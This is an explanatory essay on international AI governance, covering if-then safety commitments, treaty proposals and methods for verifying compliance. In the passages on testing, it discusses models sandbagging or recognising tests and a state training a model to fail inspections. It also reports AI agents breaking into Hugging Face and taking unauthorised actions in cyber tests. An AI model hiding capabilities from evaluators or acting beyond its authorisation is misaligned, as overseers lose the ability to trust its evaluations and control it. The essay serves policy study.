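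In a letter, Senator Bernie Sanders accused AI companies of betraying their commitments. He quoted Meta's 2025 promise to stop development if a model reached Meta's critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. California's law would let Meta delete that promise from its framework if it published the change and its reasons.

### The American case against binding rules

American and Chinese companies lead the field in AI, and the US government argues that a rule slowing American firms could give China the lead, particularly if China signed the same rule and then ignored it. The White House also sees AI as a source of growth that regulators could easily stifle. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).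 In the same speech, he said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On this view, Americans should set the rules for their own industry rather than give an international body power over it.

Trump also doubts that outsiders can supervise the technology. He told reporters that month that the models are very complex, and he expects the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department to catch people who misuse them. House Speaker Mike Johnson, discussing legislation, said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI (Duball reports both remarks).

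The competition argument is strong against a law that binds only American companies, but weaker against a treaty that also binds China. The main worry about such a treaty would be whether the United States could detect cheating. Johnson is right that fixed rules go out of date, but this is less of a problem for an if-then rule because its main burdens apply only once the capability exists. Relying on the police makes sense for ordinary crimes, but they would arrive too late to prevent a catastrophe.

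The administration's alternative is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give internal safety staff real authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. As Duball describes them, none of the four promises names a capability at which a company would have to stop.

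In December, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed that internal safety teams and outside auditors must be in place by 31 December, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. Semafor calls the accord itself "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

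The accord's clear advantage over legislation is speed. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have outside auditors at least a year before Illinois requires them. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions open. Outside auditors help only if companies have to act on the findings. On the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

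### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

China says it wants international rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control and for the United Nations to take a central role, and opposed exclusive groups of countries. In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither proposal commits China to stop a model that reaches a particular capability. China's binding domestic rules have required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023, but they largely concern content.

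In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments emphasize testing and transparency more than thresholds for stopping. The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

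After Trump and President Xi Jinping held a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the meeting said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that recorded this agreement.

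Two years earlier, the governments of Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower written statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel could be useful because governments need a way to warn each other before they can agree on a trigger. But neither side has announced a shared capability threshold or a duty to stop.

### Proposals for a treaty

Other governments have come closer to an international trigger. In September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This would be an if-then rule in which crossing a threshold triggers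 a meeting. The United States and China did not sign, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) points out. Britain did not sign at first either, according to Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026).

Britain, eight other governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, in November. The signatories promised compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The developers also promised shutdown mechanisms that cover training and internal use, but the declaration does not specify when they would have to use them. Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments are not among the signatories.

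Senior Western and Chinese scientists had asked for more through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have met since 2023 and included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they added that developers should have to show their home authorities that a system will not cross such lines. Unlike an ordinary if-then commitment, this would put the burden of proof on the developer.

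The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with robust enforcement. With a few weeks left, no such agreement is in sight.

In July 2026, 1,171 staff of AI companies made a more modest request by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The letter does not request a pause or propose a treaty. It says the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and that competition between companies and between countries pressures each not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added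 that the companies should start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier plans and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would write an if-then trigger into international law. The treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set that threshold and revise it as training becomes more efficient. Earlier proposals put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Exceeding the threshold would not stop work on the model, but it would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and risk management.

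In the second step, institutes would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings, and could demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below set levels. If the institutes found the risk of misuse or loss of control unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused. The rule would ideally cover both military and civilian models. It would make no exception for an international laboratory, whereas some earlier plans would have let such a laboratory build models that others could not. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need to include both the United States and China to be effective.

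Under this plan, the developer no longer judges its own tests, but its home government might. Deep testing requires access to secrets, so an institute may be able to test only models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. American and Chinese institutes would then each decide whether to halt their own country's companies, knowing how a pause would set their country back. States would face the same pressure that Karnofsky felt inside Anthropic. The proposal has no rule for resolving disagreements between institutes. It suggests that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but each state would remain responsible for enforcing a pause.

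"Unacceptable risk" is also a much looser trigger than the named capabilities in Karnofsky's scheme. It could cover dangers nobody had listed in advance, but it leaves more to argue about. Scholefield and colleagues concede, as Karnofsky does, that today's tests cannot settle the matter. Luca Righetti, a researcher they cite, suggests starting with a result that would convince policymakers to pause, such as one from a randomised weapons trial with novices, and working backwards to practical tests. Anthropic's inconclusive trial suggests this would be hard.

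States would also need a reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives are sharing AI's benefits and linking the treaty to trade. Robert Trager and colleagues earlier proposed that an international organisation certify countries that enforce its standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the United States and China both took part, most other countries would have a strong commercial reason to follow. Access to those two markets would be a much weaker reason for the United States or China to join.

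## Whether states could check each other's compliance

An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an assurance dilemma, in which a deal could benefit both rivals but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

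To check an if-then commitment, an inspector would need to know which large training runs exist, whether a model has the tripwire capability, whether the protections work, and whether development stopped when it should have. Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites almost immediately. Developing a way to prove what those chips have computed will probably take several years of engineering. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

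*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance alone, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table draws mainly on these two studies.

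| Method | What it reveals | What it can keep secret | How it could fail | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registers and site inspections | Number and location of declared chips | Code, data and weights | Undeclared sites, smuggled chips | Usable now, given access |
| Chips that attest to their own use | Location, operations performed, type of work | Code, data and weights | A state extracts the chip's keys or tampers with it | Location checks soon; the rest needs years of research |
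| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Content, if a jointly secured computer analyses it | Traffic that evades or deceives the tap | Pilots |
| Power sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Nearly everything else | Other heavy computing looks similar | Usable now for coarse checks |
| Cryptographic records of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Weights and data, if the re-run is secure | Code or data built to fool the check | Needs research |
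| Outside evaluators | How a model behaves in tests | Weights, if the model runs in a sealed environment | Tests miss a capability, or the model hides it | Usable, but weak as proof |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, false declarations | Anything outside a narrow list of questions | Staff stay loyal or lie well | Largely ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Little, since the target has no say | Missed sites, evidence a state cannot share | In use |

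### Finding the large training runs

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones in practice. At the practical rate, a thousand H100s would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time. That many chips draw around 100 megawatts and need industrial cooling, so the site would be hard to hide long before training finished.

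The chips are also easy to trace at the source. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. China already accepts something similar for nuclear material. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out treaty-based inspections there alongside Chinese regulators.

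Undeclared chips are the weak point in checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but located facilities holding only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

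Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. This works reliably above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. So the month-long run on 1,000 chips could take place in a building that looks ordinary from above. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state tried to hide them. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

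Whistleblowers may reveal what satellites miss. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site needs few staff, so fewer people could report it.

The main studies disagree about how small a site inspectors should consider. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that a state could spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms could quickly reduce the compute it needs. This assumption is safer for a treaty, but it means inspecting many more sites. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over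 ordinary internet connections.

### Checking what known chips have done

A register shows where chips are but not what they compute. According to Ansari, European, American and British oversight has relied on companies' own figures for what their chips compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

Inspectors could use "compute accounting", in which a state declares how it used its chips and inspectors verify a sample of the declarations. They then check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out one such run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use almost 80 percent of the centre's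 year, so a rough check would catch it.

Inspectors can verify a declared training run if the developer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data. They pick a stretch of the run, repeat it, and check whether they arrive at the next saved version. They would need a computer that both states trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to provide. Cryptography can help by letting one party run agreed code on its private data and prove that the result is genuine. Lawfare describes this as a way for the United States and China to check each other without giving up their secrets.

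Network taps copy or fingerprint the data moving between chips so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would do this without requiring either state to trust the other's processors. The proposal does not address undeclared chips.

Chips could also report their own location and use. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location, since the reply cannot travel faster than light. Ansari thinks this could be ready soon, with the servers costing under $1 million. By one estimate, tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. The counters in today's H100 are easier to adapt, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined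 state could probably falsify their readings.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes involves adding special-purpose monitoring hardware to data centres and building a jointly verified centre to analyse the results. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but expect cheats to get round the technical layers until research advances. These forecasts are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on two of the three studies by Baker, Harack, Scher and their co-authors.

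Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two verification projects already under way. The company's own pilot uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. At a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo sells engineering in this field and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but published failures would be more useful to a treaty negotiator than another design.

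Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, considers how to turn broad safety goals into claims that the two countries can check. It discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and practical arrangements will need further research and testing, so it does not offer a system that the two governments could adopt now. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar call for verification, citing 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in British cyber tests.

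### Inspection and espionage

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often make up for immature technology if states give them enough access. For example, inspectors could confirm that a data centre has divided its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. They would need to see the cables to do this, but not the code. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but could not efficiently share the updates needed for a large training run.

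More access also means more opportunity to spy. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even a routine record of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Better AI makes it easier both to spot cheating in such records and to extract secrets from them. A state that fears this will share less, which will make its rival more suspicious and lead it to demand more, and the two may end up further from agreement than when they began.

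States would have to agree on how much certainty is enough, and better instruments will not settle that question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections. States negotiating an AI treaty could have the same dispute over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), however, finds that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems in verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed.

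### Whether a model has the tripwire capability

Compute is a poor measure of capability because the operations needed to reach a given level have historically fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, matching the month-long run on 1,000 chips would take about 333 chips after one year and about 12 after four, for a run of the same length. Governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit, or it would catch fewer and fewer dangerous models.

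A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run of its own. In distillation, it trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the smaller model benefits from computing that does not appear in its own total. Ansari also lists fine-tuning an existing model and giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. An if-then treaty would therefore need to require tests of the models themselves.

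Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would. Under a 1987 missile treaty, they used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

Part of the testing problem is technical and probably solvable. A secure area on a chip could run only code that both states had approved, letting foreign evaluators test a model without copying its weights. They could also check that the tested weights match those of the model in use. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and Ansari reports that the secure mode on current AI chips does not yet work across many chips at once.

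Interpreting a test result is harder. A model may score poorly because it lacks a skill, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it held back. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", among the unsolved problems. Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, which makes this worry more serious.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it, but an inspector cannot assume that the model acts the same way when it does not suspect a test. Between rival states, a government could also have a model trained to recognise the inspectors' tests and fail them on purpose.

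If an evaluation shows that a model helps novices complete a dangerous task, that is good evidence of danger. Failing to find the capability is much weaker evidence of safety, but an if-then treaty would depend on such negative results every time it allowed work to continue.

### Whether protections work and pauses hold

In Karnofsky's weapons example, a model near the tripwire must resist determined misuse, and its weights must be safe from theft. Outside teams could try to break the safeguards and then confirm that customers are using the model they tested. These checks would not detect a secret copy without safeguards. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre, so that inspectors know where every copy runs.

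Security against model theft is harder to inspect. The strongest standards aim to keep out foreign governments, but a treaty would let one of those governments inspect those defenses. Testing the safeguards against misuse poses a similar problem, because a team that finds a way past them also learns how to misuse the model. Inspectors from a neutral body might reduce both problems, although each state would have to trust them.

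A complete shutdown is comparatively easy to verify at a known site, because inspectors can cut the power and check that it stays off. But a company would want its chips to keep serving customers while training stopped, so inspectors would need the bandwidth limits or compute accounting described above. Researchers could also continue developing better algorithms with very little computing power.

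A pause becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a rival six months behind, while both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause. The longer they wait, the faster either could advance if it secretly restarted. In Gan's example, the time the rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The leader has to monitor more closely as its time to respond shrinks, and after about 19 months deterring a secret restart costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start.

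Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the exact dates matter less than the mechanism. Limits on new chips would presumably delay those dates. Inspectors also have to find a violation early because, as Daley observes, discovering a training run after a state has trained and copied the model gives no warning.

### The case for prohibition

These difficulties are the best argument for forbidding large training runs outright. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI also wants an international halt to the most powerful systems, and the advocacy group ControlAI has its own plan, *A Narrow Path*.

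MIRI's draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

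Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An if-then rule takes effect only when testers see signs of danger. If they see them late, the dangerous model already exists, someone may steal or copy it, and governments must police its use as well as its training. A model that can automate AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would make limits on hardware less effective.

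A cap also leaves less to argue about. Two states that distrust each other could more easily agree on whether a training run passed 10²⁴ operations than on whether a model meaningfully helps a weapons maker, where Karnofsky's "grey zone" leaves much open to dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The most obvious objection to a cap is that it gives up the benefits of larger models even if the dangerous capability never arrives, whereas an if-then rule would then require little beyond testing. Scher and colleagues expect the halt could last for decades. They accept that it would cost industry money, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies this. Someone who puts the risk far lower, or expects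 good warning of the danger, will probably prefer the if-then rule.

A cap does not solve the problem of small or hidden runs either. After four years of normal progress, the 12 chips in the earlier example would fall below the draft's limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters. MIRI therefore proposes banning research that makes AI more capable and allowing only approved techniques in medium-sized runs. Inspectors would then have to watch perhaps tens of thousands of researchers as well as the chips, which is far more intrusive than counting operations.

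A higher cap would be easier to police but would allow more dangerous models. ControlAI's plan would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations and require licences above 10²⁵. A run at that upper limit would occupy a million H100s for 29 days, or 100,000 for more than nine months. It would be much harder to hide than a run at MIRI's limit, which needs a thousandth of the computing power, but it could also produce a far more capable model.

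Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Under an if-then provision in their draft, the technical body could pause an approved run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also relies on compute and test results.
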